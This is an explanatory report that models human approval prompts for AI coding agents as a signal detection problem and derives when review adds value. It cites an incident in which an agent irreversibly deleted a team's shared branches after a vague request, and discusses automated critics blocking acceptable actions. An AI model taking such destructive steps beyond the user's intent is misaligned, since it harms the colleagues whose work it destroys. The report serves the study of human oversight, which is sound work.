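# Signal detection models of the expected value of a human approval step

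## The approval step as a detection problem

An approval step holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. Approval steps are familiar from coding agents, which use a language model to read files, edit code and run commands on a developer's machine. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shell commands need approval but file reads do not, according to the company's documentation. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, has an automatic setting that still asks before it edits files outside the working directory or runs a command that needs the network.

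The reviewer who answers an approval prompt will approve some bad commands and reject some good ones, and reading the prompts takes time. Signal detection theory models yes-or-no decisions like this one, made on noisy evidence. It describes the reviewer with two numbers: sensitivity (how well they tell good commands from bad) and criterion (how much evidence they need before saying yes). One can calculate how much the reviewer's verdict is worth, and when the approval step is a net loss, from these two numbers, the frequency of bad commands, the harm from each kind of error and the value of the reviewer's time.

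### Four outcomes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a typical case, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel lines of work on a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose the command had stopped at a prompt first. The action is either harmful, meaning that the reviewer ought to stop it, or acceptable, and the reviewer either rejects or approves it. That makes four outcomes:

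| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Hit | Miss |
| **Acceptable action** | False alarm | Correct approval |

Here, harm is the "signal" and rejection is the "yes". The mathematics doesn't require this choice. Making approval the "yes" leaves the sensitivity unchanged and only reverses the sign of the criterion. But the choice does make some textbook terms confusing. In textbooks, a "correct rejection" means the observer rightly denies that a signal is there, whereas in an approval step it means the reviewer lets a good action run. "Liberal" and "conservative" are even more confusing. In standard usage, as in a 2021 Acoustics Today article on the hearing researcher David M. Green, a liberal observer is very willing to report a signal and a conservative one is reluctant, so a "liberal" reviewer rejects a lot. "Strict" and "lenient" are safer terms.

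Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate H is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer rejects. The corresponding approval rates are 1 − H and 1 − F. Each rate is calculated within one row of the table, so neither H nor F depends on the base rate p, the share of proposed actions that are harmful. Both do depend on how "harmful" is defined. In the branch example, the same command is harmful or acceptable depending on what the user intended.

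The two errors also cause losses of different sizes. The loss averted, L, is what the user saves when the reviewer rejects a harmful action instead of approving it. The blocking loss, B, is what the user loses when the reviewer rejects an acceptable action instead of approving it.

### Two distributions of suspicion

The model assumes that a reviewer who looks at a proposed action feels some degree of suspicion, which a single number can represent. Harmful actions arouse more suspicion on average than acceptable ones, but the levels overlap. A routine cleanup of temporary files can look alarming, and a script that uploads a password can look harmless because it has a dull name. The equal-variance Gaussian version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of action, with the same spread but a higher mean for harmful ones.

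Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell harmful actions from acceptable ones. The criterion (c) is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the two means, so a higher c means fewer rejections. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) stresses that when an observer makes an error, their impression on that occasion really did differ from the facts, so the error is not a guess. A reviewer who approves the deletion of the server's branches may have read the command and thought it looked fine.

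With the midpoint as zero, the harmful curve has its mean at d'/2 and the acceptable curve at −d'/2. The share of each curve that lies above the criterion is then

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)  and  F = Φ(−d'/2 − c),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Running this backwards, with z as the inverse of Φ, turns observed rates into the two parameters:

d' = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

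Suppose a reviewer rejects 77% of harmful actions and 23% of acceptable ones. A spreadsheet or statistics package gives z(0.77) = 0.74 and z(0.23) = −0.74, so d' is 0.74 − (−0.74) = 1.48, or about 1.5. The criterion c is 0, which means the reviewer's threshold is halfway between the two means.

There is a second way to state the same cut-off, which becomes useful once costs enter. The likelihood-ratio criterion β is how many times likelier the evidence at the cut-off is under "harmful" than under "acceptable". For two bell curves of equal spread centred on d'/2 and −d'/2, the logarithm of that ratio at suspicion level x is

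−(x − d'/2)²/2 + (x + d'/2)²/2 = x × d'.

At the cut-off, x equals c, so ln β = c × d'. A reviewer with β = 1 rejects as soon as the evidence favours "harmful" at all, while a reviewer with β = 4 waits until the evidence is four times as likely under "harmful" as under "safe". *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition*, a 2022 paper, uses the same formula for people sorting images of hazardous scenes from safe ones, and also treats β = 1 as neutral.

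A reviewer can change the criterion far more easily than the sensitivity. Sliding c while d' stays at 1.5 produces these pairs of rates:

| Criterion c | β | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Each pair is an operating point, and a plot of H against F for every possible criterion is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. This reviewer can catch 96% of harmful actions or keep false alarms down to 4%, but cannot do both. Telling the reviewer to be more careful moves them along the curve. Only something that improves the evidence, such as a clearer display of what a command will do or more knowledge of the code base, raises the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked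 harmful action looks more suspicious to this reviewer than a randomly picked acceptable one. At d' = 1.5, it is 0.86.

The standard case assumes a reviewer with d' = 1.5 and stakes of L = 100 × B. Both values are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimated from data. At these stakes, if a needless rejection delays the agent by one minute while it finds another route, a harmful action takes an hour and forty minutes to repair. That is a minor setback, far less serious than losing a production database.

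The equal-variance assumption may also be wrong. Wixted notes that measured ROC curves often depart from it, and that researchers then use either a variant of d' that allows unequal variances or the area under the curve, which doesn't assume normal distributions. Harmful agent actions might have a larger variance than harmless ones, since they range from blatant to nearly invisible.

Inattention is probably the bigger problem for approval prompts. Suppose our reviewer reads only every second prompt, at the usual H = 0.77 and F = 0.23, and approves the rest unread. Over all prompts, H falls to 0.385 and F to 0.115, which gives d' = 0.9 and c = 0.75. The reviewer still judges the prompts they read as well as before, but these values are the same as those of a less discerning and more lenient person who reads every prompt. So d' computed from behaviour at a prompt measures how well the approval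 step discriminates in practice, which can be well below what the same person could achieve with full attention.

### What accuracy and approval rates leave out

The share of verdicts a reviewer gets right is a simpler score, but it can differ between reviewers who are equally good at telling the cases apart. Wixted gives the example of a memory test in which people sort 50 faces, half of which they have seen before. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Another has rates of 98% and 50%. Their memories are equally good, with a d' of about 2.0 for both, but the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, because the second says "old" more readily (c is −1 instead of 0).

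For approval prompts the distortion is larger, because harmful actions are presumably much rarer than one in two. Consider three invented reviewers who each see 1,000 proposed actions, 20 of them harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions rejected (of 20) | Acceptable actions rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the prompts (d' ≈ 1.5, c ≈ 0.8) | 10 | 60 | 93% | 93% |
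| Rejects 7% at random (d' = 0) | 1.4 on average | 68.6 on average | 93% | 91% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 98% |

The reviewer who never stops anything has the highest accuracy of the three, and the other two have the same approval rate. Yet at L = 100 × B, the first reviewer's rejections save 10 × 100 − 60 = 940 times B compared with approving everything, while the random reviewer's save about 71 times B, not counting the reviewers' time.

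The trouble with the approval rate is easy to state. The share of actions that a reviewer rejects is pH + (1 − p)F, which is one observed number and three unknowns. This matters because approval rates are the figures that companies tend to have. Anthropic's engineers wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and infers from it that many users click through by reflex, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The inference may well be right, but the rate does not support it by itself. If 3% of the proposed commands were harmful, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve exactly 97%. The same post contrasts that 97% with the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, of which users reject 39%, and takes the gap as a sign of closer scrutiny.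 It could equally mean that more plans than commands are flawed, or that turning down a plan costs the user less. (Anthropic also ran an experiment with planted dangerous commands, which is much better evidence on this question because the experimenters knew which actions were harmful.)

Results on harmful actions alone are not enough to judge a reviewer either. A reviewer who stopped all 25 planted harmful commands might be excellent at spotting them or simply rejecting everything. Wixted reports that researchers still make this mistake surprisingly often, testing only one kind of item and calling the result accuracy. An organisation that looks only at its incident reports makes a similar mistake, because those reports record misses but not false alarms.

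A recent experiment on automated reviewers shows a use and a limit of the two-number description. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models accept or reject another model's recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. As here, they counted rejecting an error as a hit. They varied the account of the work that came with each recommendation, from nothing to a long walkthrough that claimed to have checked every requirement. The hit rate, pooled over the models, stayed between 99.3% and 100%, but the most susceptible model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. An accuracy score would have shown only that this model got worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the longer accounts made it stricter and left its ability to detect errors intact.

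That reading is plausible, but hit rates so close to 100% can neither confirm it nor rule it out. For d' to stay fixed while F climbs from 58% to 96%, the hit rate would have to rise from 99.3% to about 99.997%, and 57 judgments of flawed work per model and condition are too few to detect that difference. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are a bigger problem because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to replace a perfect score on N items with (N − 0.5)/N, which makes d' depend partly on N. Separating sensitivity from criterion requires a test hard enough that reviewers produce both misses and false alarms.

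### From radio receivers to AI oversight

Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that noise in the observer causes errors, such as sometimes judging the lighter of two weights to be the heavier. The modern theory dates from the early 1950s, when work in statistics and the experimental study of perception converged on it. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) traces one strand to engineers who wanted to measure how well a receiver picks a radio signal out of noise, a problem that radar had made urgent. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the method to human observers of faint signals, and in 1966 David Green and Swets published the book that spread it through psychology. Diagnostic medicine adopted ROC analysis in the 1970s and 1980s. Applying the theory requires only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so it can be used for a person, a machine or the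 two together.

That generality made it attractive to people who supervise automated systems. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, considered operators in cockpits, power plants and automated factories who act when an alarm calls them, and modelled the operator and the alarm as two noisy detectors whose errors partly coincide. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, later measured the human's share in determining the outcome and found that it is often low even when the human has major functions. Their measure comes from information theory, so it reflects how much the person's decisions affect the outcome, but not how much money or damage is at stake. For example, the reviewer in the table changes few outcomes by stopping ten bad commands in a thousand, but those outcomes would have been expensive.

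Signal detection theory has only recently been applied to AI oversight in general. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note that laws and guidelines call for effective human oversight in high-risk settings, and argue that such oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. They propose using signal detection theory to study what affects an overseer's sensitivity and response bias, the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. They group the influences into those of the task, the system and the person. They focus mostly on unfair outputs, where the theory is harder to apply because somebody must choose a standard of fairness before a verdict can count as a hit or a false alarm. An approval step raises the same difficulty whenever the user's instruction was vague, as "clean up old branches" was.

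Langer and colleagues offer a framework for studying error detection, but they do not estimate its value. Deciding whether a particular check is worth having requires p, L, B and the cost of the reviewer's time as well as d' and c. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, broader framework, in which oversight is effective insofar as it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that criterion alone, a reviewer who rejected every action would be fully effective. Gaube and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring oversight to respect economic constraints and by describing a more demanding form of it in which the overseer also trusts the system when it works well. They do not say how many needless refusals a given reduction in harm would justify.

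## What one approval step is worth

An approval step is worth the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. The simplest baseline is an agent that runs every action without human review, which is what a user gets by turning off approval prompts.

### From four outcomes to one formula

Write u for what each outcome is worth to the user, on any common scale such as money or minutes of work. Without review, every harmful action becomes a miss and every acceptable action a correct approval, so the average value per action is

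p × u(miss) + (1 − p) × u(correct approval).

With review, the reviewer turns a share H of the harmful actions into hits and a share F of the acceptable ones into false alarms. Each action also costs k to review. The average becomes

p[H × u(hit) + (1 − H) × u(miss)] + (1 − p)[F × u(false alarm) + (1 − F) × u(correct approval)] − k.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

V = pH[u(hit) − u(miss)] − (1 − p)F[u(correct approval) − u(false alarm)] − k.

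The first bracket is the loss averted, L, and the second is the blocking loss, B. So

**V = pHL − (1 − p)FB − k.**

V is the average gain per proposed action. The first term is the harm the reviewer's rejections prevent, and the second is the good work they block. Approved actions affect V only through k, because they turn out as they would have without a reviewer.

For X-ray reading, Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976) argued in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* that the usefulness of a diagnostic study depends on the consequences of each type of right and wrong decision and on the study's overhead cost, which corresponds to k.

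### What belongs in L, B and k

In the branch deletion example, suppose the user would lose 102 minutes by approving the deletion, mostly to restoring branches from colleagues' copies, and 2 minutes by rejecting it, because they would have to restate the request. L is the difference, 100 minutes.

B works the same way. Suppose the agent asks to run a script that would save the user half an hour, the user says no, and the agent gets the same result another way one minute later. B is one minute, because the user still gets the half hour that the action was worth. If the rejection had ended the task, B would have been the whole half hour.

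Using totals instead of differences can badly distort the answer. A loss that occurs whatever the reviewer does should be left out, however large it is. A nightly backup makes approved deletions easier to undo, so it lowers both L and the value of the prompt that guards against deletions. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* makes the same point about weather warnings, where a user can pay for protection, such as gritting a road, or risk a loss. He starts with a different cost for each of the four combinations of action and weather, then shows that all that matters is what protection costs when the bad weather doesn't come and how much of the loss it would prevent when it does. In Douer and Meyer's model of a weapons operator, the four payoffs also affect the best decision rule only through two differences.

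The review cost k covers everything the user incurs before knowing the verdict: the time spent reading the prompt, the agent's idle time while it waits, and the effort of returning to the interrupted task. Delay after a rejection belongs in B, and counting it in k as well would understate the value of review. Users may also learn something about what the agent is doing by reading prompts, and those who value that can subtract its value from k.

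The value of the step also depends on whose losses go into the formula. Douer and Meyer point out that a system's designers and its operators may value the same outcomes differently. With an approval prompt, for example, the developer at the keyboard bears k and B, but much of L may fall on colleagues whose branches are deleted. It may then be sensible for that developer to approve without checking, even when the step is worth a lot to the team.

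V is a long-run average, so it treats one loss of 1,000 minutes as equal to ten losses of 100. Many people would rather avoid the single large loss. To account for this, Richardson replaces minutes lost with utilities, which measure how much a person minds each outcome. The derivation stays the same, and the change usually raises L relative to B.

### When free review beats no review

Set k to zero for now. Review then has positive value when pHL is greater than (1 − p)FB. Dividing both sides by pFL gives

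**H/F > (1 − p)B / (pL).**

The left side is how many times as likely the reviewer is to reject a harmful action as an acceptable one. The right side is the number of acceptable actions for each harmful one, multiplied by B/L, the loss from a needless rejection relative to the harm. If there are 99 acceptable actions for each harmful one and L = 100 × B, the right side is 0.99, and any reviewer who does better than chance satisfies the inequality. With 999 acceptable actions, the right side is 9.99, so the reviewer must be about ten times as likely to reject a harmful action as an acceptable one.

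The ratio H/F determines whether free review is worth having, but it is a bad way to rank reviewers. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, compares two invented tests on 1,200 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Test A detects 140 of the ill patients and raises 100 false alarms; test B detects 80 and raises 40. H/F is 7 for test A and 10 for test B. But if detecting an ill patient does 100 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, test A is worth more because it detects 60 more ill patients. Its net benefit is 13,900 times the harm of one false alarm, compared with 7,960 times for test B. Both tests are 87% accurate, but comparing them by accuracy amounts to setting L = B, which makes them equally valuable (140 − 100 = 80 − 40).

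Now consider a reviewer who rejects a share r of all actions without reading them. H and F both equal r, so

V = r[pL − (1 − p)B].

The bracket is the gain from refusing everything instead of approving everything. If it is negative, approving everything is the better default, and each random rejection makes matters worse on average. If it is positive, random rejection beats approving everything, but only because it goes part of the way towards refusing everything. This is why the earlier random reviewer, who rejected 7% of actions, appeared to save 71 times B. One action in fifty was harmful in that example, which at L = 100 × B is enough to make refusing everything better than approving everything.

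The value of any free reviewer splits into a part due to telling actions apart and a part that a random reviewer would produce too:

V = (H − F)pL + F[pL − (1 − p)B].

The first term is the value added by the reviewer's ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The second is the value of rejecting actions at random at the rate F. When harmful actions are rare, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first, even if the reviewer is skilled.

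### The same reviewer in two settings

Both columns assume the standard reviewer with the criterion at the midpoint (H = 0.773, F = 0.227), free review, and L = 100 × B. They differ only in how often the agent proposes something harmful.

| Per 1,000 actions | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful actions rejected | 7.73 | 0.773 |
| Harm prevented | 773.0B | 77.3B |
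| Acceptable actions rejected | 224.7 | 226.8 |
| Good work blocked | 224.7B | 226.8B |
| Net value | +548.3B | −149.5B |
| **Value per action** | **+0.55B** | **−0.15B** |

If B is one minute, the step saves about 33 seconds per action in the first setting and wastes about 9 seconds in the second. The reviewer is equally skilled in both, and false alarms barely change because almost all actions are acceptable either way, but the second setting has only a tenth as much harm to prevent. The step breaks even at a base rate of about 0.29%, or one harmful action in roughly 340.

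In the second setting, the split above gives +0.05B for discernment and −0.20B for rejecting 22.7% of actions at random. Holding H and F fixed is somewhat artificial here, because a reviewer who knew how rare harmful actions were could raise the criterion and reject fewer actions.

Weather forecasts show the same pattern with real data. Richardson evaluated a five-day forecast of whether more than 1 mm of rain or snow would fall in 24 hours, using the winter of 2001–02 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. All users faced the same frequency of wet days, but they differed in the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevented. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit.

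The equivalent ratio for an approval step is B/(L + B), which is about 0.01 in the standard case. That is low but not unprecedented. Richardson cites published estimates of 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on an aircraft.

L is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it averages over accidents that mostly haven't happened. One can instead solve the formula for the value of L at which review breaks even. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) takes this approach to the software that surrounds an agent, computing how costly an erroneous completion would have to be before a configuration that lets fewer of them through is worth its price. For a free approval step the break-even loss is

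L* = (1 − p)FB / (pH).

The standard reviewer's L* is about 29 × B at a base rate of 1% and about 293 × B at 0.1%. If B is one minute, L* is about half an hour at the higher base rate and just under five hours at the lower one. A team that can't estimate its average loss from a harmful command may still be fairly sure whether that loss is more than five hours.

### The most that any reviewer could add

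A perfect reviewer rejects every harmful action and no acceptable one, so H = 1 and F = 0. If the review is also free, its value over approving everything is pL.

But approving everything may be a poor default. Refusing everything means H = F = 1, which the formula values at pL − (1 − p)B. The perfect reviewer beats that by (1 − p)B, the value of all the good work that blanket refusal would block. A sensible user without a reviewer would pick the better of the two defaults, so the most that review can add is

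**the smaller of pL and (1 − p)B.**

In the standard case, with a base rate of 1%, this ceiling is 0.99B per action. Refusing everything is better than approving everything by 0.01B in that case, so the standard reviewer's gain over the better default is 0.54B, not 0.55B. At a base rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is 0.1B, or six seconds per action if B is one minute. Training reviewers or displaying commands better could not raise the step's value above that.

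Review is most useful when the two defaults, approving and rejecting, are equally good, at p = B/(L + B), or about 0.99% in the standard case. The ceiling is highest there, and, as Richardson shows for forecasts, a fallible check with given hit and false-alarm rates also captures its largest share of the ceiling at that point. The share is H − F, or about 55% for the standard reviewer.

Decision analysts call this ceiling the expected value of perfect information. In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, described it by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact before a decision, and asking how much the decision maker should pay. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work for the definition as the expected monetary benefit of learning an outcome before choosing. It equals the average payoff from choosing after the truth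 is known, minus the average payoff of the best choice made without knowing it.

The ceiling can be calculated from p, L and B alone, and a low one is enough to rule out a check, but a high one is not enough to justify it. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives the example of an oil company deciding whether to drill a well worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. For a company that is indifferent to risk, Bickel's formula values the survey at only about $0.83 million, even though perfect information would be worth almost $4 million. Treating the survey as "half as good" as perfect information would make it seem worth roughly its price. The survey is worth much less because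 the company already leans towards drilling, and results this noisy seldom give it a good enough reason to change its mind.

### Whether the verdict can change the decision

Howard's clairvoyant is worth nothing to someone who would make the same choice whatever the answer. The same test applies to a fallible reviewer, and Bayes' rule shows how much a verdict should move someone who knows the reviewer's record. Among the actions that the reviewer rejects, the share that is harmful is

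pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

At a base rate of 1%, a rejection by the standard reviewer raises the probability of harm to 3.3%, and an approval lowers it to 0.3%. Rejecting and approving are equally good at a probability of 0.99%, which lies between these two values, so the better choice depends on the reviewer's verdict.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a rejection raises the probability of harm only to 0.34%, so an ideal decision maker would let the action run anyway. The reviewer's opinion carries information, since a rejection more than triples the probability of harm, but it has zero value because it doesn't change what anyone should do.

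The approval step nevertheless has a value of −0.15B in this setting, because a rejection takes effect immediately. Information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker who is free to ignore it, but the reviewer's verdict at an approval step is binding. Intuitions about the value of a second opinion can therefore be wrong when the reviewer has a veto.

*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) gives a similar rule for when an agent should consult a critic, a language model whose suggestion can replace the agent's next action. The paper proves that the agent should call the critic only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the call. It approximates the improvement as the probability that the agent is wrong, times the probability that the critic corrects it, times the average gain from a correction. In this report's notation,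 the condition is pHL > k.

That approximation has no equivalent of (1 − p)FB, the loss when the critic overrides an action that was fine. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this loss can be large. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 33.0% of the time with no critic, 62.0% with a critic at every step, and 78.3% when it called the critic only at steps where it was unsure which action to take. If the additional calls had only added computing time, they would not have lowered the success rate. Park and colleagues also list wrong suggestions by the critic among the failures they observed. Bad advice may not account for the whole gap, though, because the agent was also training on its own successful runs, and constant critique gives a model much more text to process.

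## Where the reviewer should set the criterion

When one action in a thousand is harmful and L = 100 × B, the standard reviewer loses 0.15B per action with the criterion at the midpoint. Raising the criterion reduces that loss only up to a point, because it also lets more harmful actions through.

### When one more rejection pays

Suppose the reviewer lowers the criterion by a tiny amount δ. The only verdicts that change are those on actions whose suspicion lies between c − δ and c, which the reviewer used to approve and now rejects. Write f_h and f_a for the heights of the harmful and acceptable curves at c. Harmful actions in that thin strip make up a share p × f_h × δ of everything the agent proposes, and rejecting each one saves L. Acceptable actions in the strip make up a share (1 − p) × f_a × δ, and rejecting each one costs B. The extra rejections pay if

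p × f_h × L > (1 − p) × f_a × B.

Dividing both sides by p × f_a × L leaves f_h/f_a on the left, which is the likelihood ratio β at the cut-off. The reviewer should keep lowering the criterion while β is above the right-hand side and stop when the two are equal:

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × (B/L).

In the equal-variance model, β increases with c, so only one criterion satisfies this equation, and it is the best one. The review cost k does not appear because it is the same whether the reviewer approves or rejects the action. It affects only the decision whether to review at all.

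β* is also a slope. Lowering the criterion by δ raises the hit rate by f_h × δ and the false-alarm rate by f_a × δ, so the ROC curve climbs at a rate of f_h/f_a. Near the bottom left of the curve, where the reviewer rejects only the most alarming actions, each additional false alarm buys many hits. Near the top right it buys almost none. The best operating point is where the slope equals β*.

*The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, from the US National Academies, applies the same rule to an invented cancer screening programme. Detecting a case early adds half a year of survival and a false positive subtracts 0.05 years, so a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best slope is 0.90, and the test detects 80% of cases and flags 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the best slope is 9.9, and the criterion should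 be stricter, so that the same test detects only 42% of cases and flags 1% of healthy people.

To turn β* into a place on the suspicion scale, use ln β = c × d':

c* = ln β*/d'.

Douer and Meyer use the same formula for their weapons operator. Some textbooks measure the criterion from the mean of the "no signal" curve instead of the midpoint, which adds d'/2 to its value. Michael Landy's handbook chapter, also called *Signal Detection Theory*, does this, so its criterion for a neutral observer is d'/2 instead of 0.

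A reviewer who thinks in probabilities can apply the same rule by rejecting whenever, after reading the prompt, they put the probability of harm above the break-even point of B/(L + B), or 0.99% in the standard case. This threshold depends only on L and B. The base rate instead affects the reviewer's estimate of the probability, because the same alarming command is less likely to be harmful when harm is rare. In the standard case, a harmful action is a hundred times as bad as a needless refusal, so the reviewer should reject even an action that is 98% likely to be fine.

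### How base rate, costs and skill move the criterion

The logarithm of β* is ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln(L/B), so, as Landy points out, base rates and payoffs have additive effects on the best criterion. Landy adds that these effects oppose each other for an airport baggage screener, because bombs are rare, which calls for a high criterion, but missing one is disastrous, which calls for a low one. In the standard case with a base rate of 1%, the two terms are 4.595 and 4.605. They almost cancel, which is why the midpoint happened to be a good criterion there.

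When harmful actions are rare, a tenfold fall in p has nearly the same effect as a tenfold fall in L/B. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% multiplies β* by 10.09, while dividing L/B by ten multiplies it by 10. Either change raises c* by about 1.5 for the standard reviewer. The two effects differ more when harmful actions are common. For example, reducing p from 50% to 5% multiplies β* by 19.

The table gives the best criterion for a reviewer with d' = 1.5. The last column is the gain per action from free review, compared with the better of approving everything and refusing everything.

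| Base rate p | L/B | β* | c* | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | Share approved | Gain over better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 77% | 0.54B |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.099 | −1.54 | 0.989 | 0.79 | 21% | 0.10B |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.0099 | −3.08 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.003B |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.99 | 1.53 | 0.22 | 0.011 | 98.9% | 0.010B |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 77% | 0.55B |
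| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.0999 | −1.54 | 0.989 | 0.78 | 22% | 0.10B |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99.99 | 3.07 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.00004B |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9.999 | 1.53 | 0.22 | 0.011 | 98.9% | 0.010B |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 77% | 0.55B |

Rows with about the same β* are nearly identical, regardless of which inputs produce it. At p = 0.1% and L = 100 × B, raising the criterion from the midpoint to 1.53 turns the loss of 0.15B into a gain of 0.010B. If B is one minute, that gain is only 0.6 seconds per action, less than the time it takes to read a prompt.

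The gain is also small when β* is far below 1. With p = 1% and L = 1,000 × B, the best reviewer saves 9.11B per action compared with approving everything, but refusing everything would save 9.01B without any review.

Sensitivity matters because c* is ln β* divided by d'. When β* is 1, every reviewer should use the midpoint, but otherwise a weaker reviewer must move further from it. At p = 0.1% and L = 100 × B, a reviewer with d' = 1 should set the criterion at 2.3, and will then reject only 3.6% of harmful actions and 0.25% of acceptable ones. At d' = 0.5 the criterion is 4.6, which in practice means approving everything. At d' = 3 it is 0.77, and the reviewer rejects 77% of harmful actions and 1.2% of acceptable ones. When β* is below 1, the criterion moves towards rejection instead. At β* = 0.1, a reviewer with d' = 1 should reject 96% of acceptable actions, because their impression that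 an action is harmless is rarely reliable enough to justify risking such a harmful miss. Douer and Meyer similarly prove that when a machine advises an operator, the operator's best cut-offs move towards the midpoint as the operator's own sensitivity rises.

Estimates of p and L will usually be rough, so the reviewer may set the criterion too high or too low. In the standard case with p = 1%, setting c at 0.5 instead of −0.01 only reduces the value from 0.55B to 0.49B. At p = 0.1%, the loss depends on the direction of the error. A criterion 0.5 too high (about 2.0) still yields 0.008B of the available 0.010B, while one 0.5 too low (about 1.0) yields almost nothing. So when harm is rare and review is free, it is safer to err towards approving.

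Rules that leave out p or the costs can do much worse. Al-Labadi, Evans and Liang (2022), in *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio*, note that two popular ways of picking a cut-off, including Youden's index (which maximises H − F), ignore how common the disease is. For a reviewer with equal-variance curves, Youden's index always picks the midpoint, so it would produce the loss of 0.15B at p = 0.1%. Al-Labadi and colleagues prefer to minimise the total number of errors given the prevalence. They suggest considering costs separately because they are often hard to quantify. That is defensible for a statistician reporting on a test, but whoever sets the criterion at an approval step has to account for costs, and counting errors equally amounts to setting L = B. At a base rate of 1%, the standard reviewer would then use β = 99 and catch about 1% of harmful actions.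 If L is really 100 × B, this captures only about 2% of the value that the best criterion would.

The same issue arises when developers tune a language model that has to decide whether to act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that they could move a model's criterion by training it to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activations they had altered. Its sensitivity did not change significantly. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready, as expected if all their criteria moved in the same direction while the best criterion stayed fixed. But the best criterion depends on the benchmark's mix of cases and on treating both errors as equally bad, so an automated reviewer with the best criterion for a balanced test could be far too strict where harm is rare and easy to undo.

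### The best reviewer's approval rate

At p = 0.1% and L = 100 × B, a reviewer with d' = 1.5 who sets the criterion perfectly approves 98.9% of actions and misses 78% of the harmful ones. On average, this reviewer stops one harmful action and raises about 52 false alarms in every 4,600 actions. Stopping the harmful action saves 100B and the false alarms lose 52B, so the net gain over those 4,600 actions is 48B.

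This reviewer approves 99% of commands, including most of the dangerous ones, and 98% of their objections are wrong. Someone who reads every prompt carefully can still have this record, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show inattention.

The approval rate also doesn't show how well a reviewer can tell harmful actions from safe ones. In the same setting, a reviewer with d' = 3 and the best criterion for that sensitivity approves 98.8% of actions, almost exactly the same share as the reviewer with d' = 1.5, but catches 77% of harmful actions instead of 22%.

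A low approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is strict enough, either. If L is 10,000 × B at the same base rate, the best reviewer with d' = 1.5 approves only 22% of actions. A reviewer with the same d' who sets the criterion at the midpoint approves 77%. That reviewer may look strict compared with most users of coding agents, but is much too lenient, missing 23% of harmful actions when the best reviewer misses 1%.

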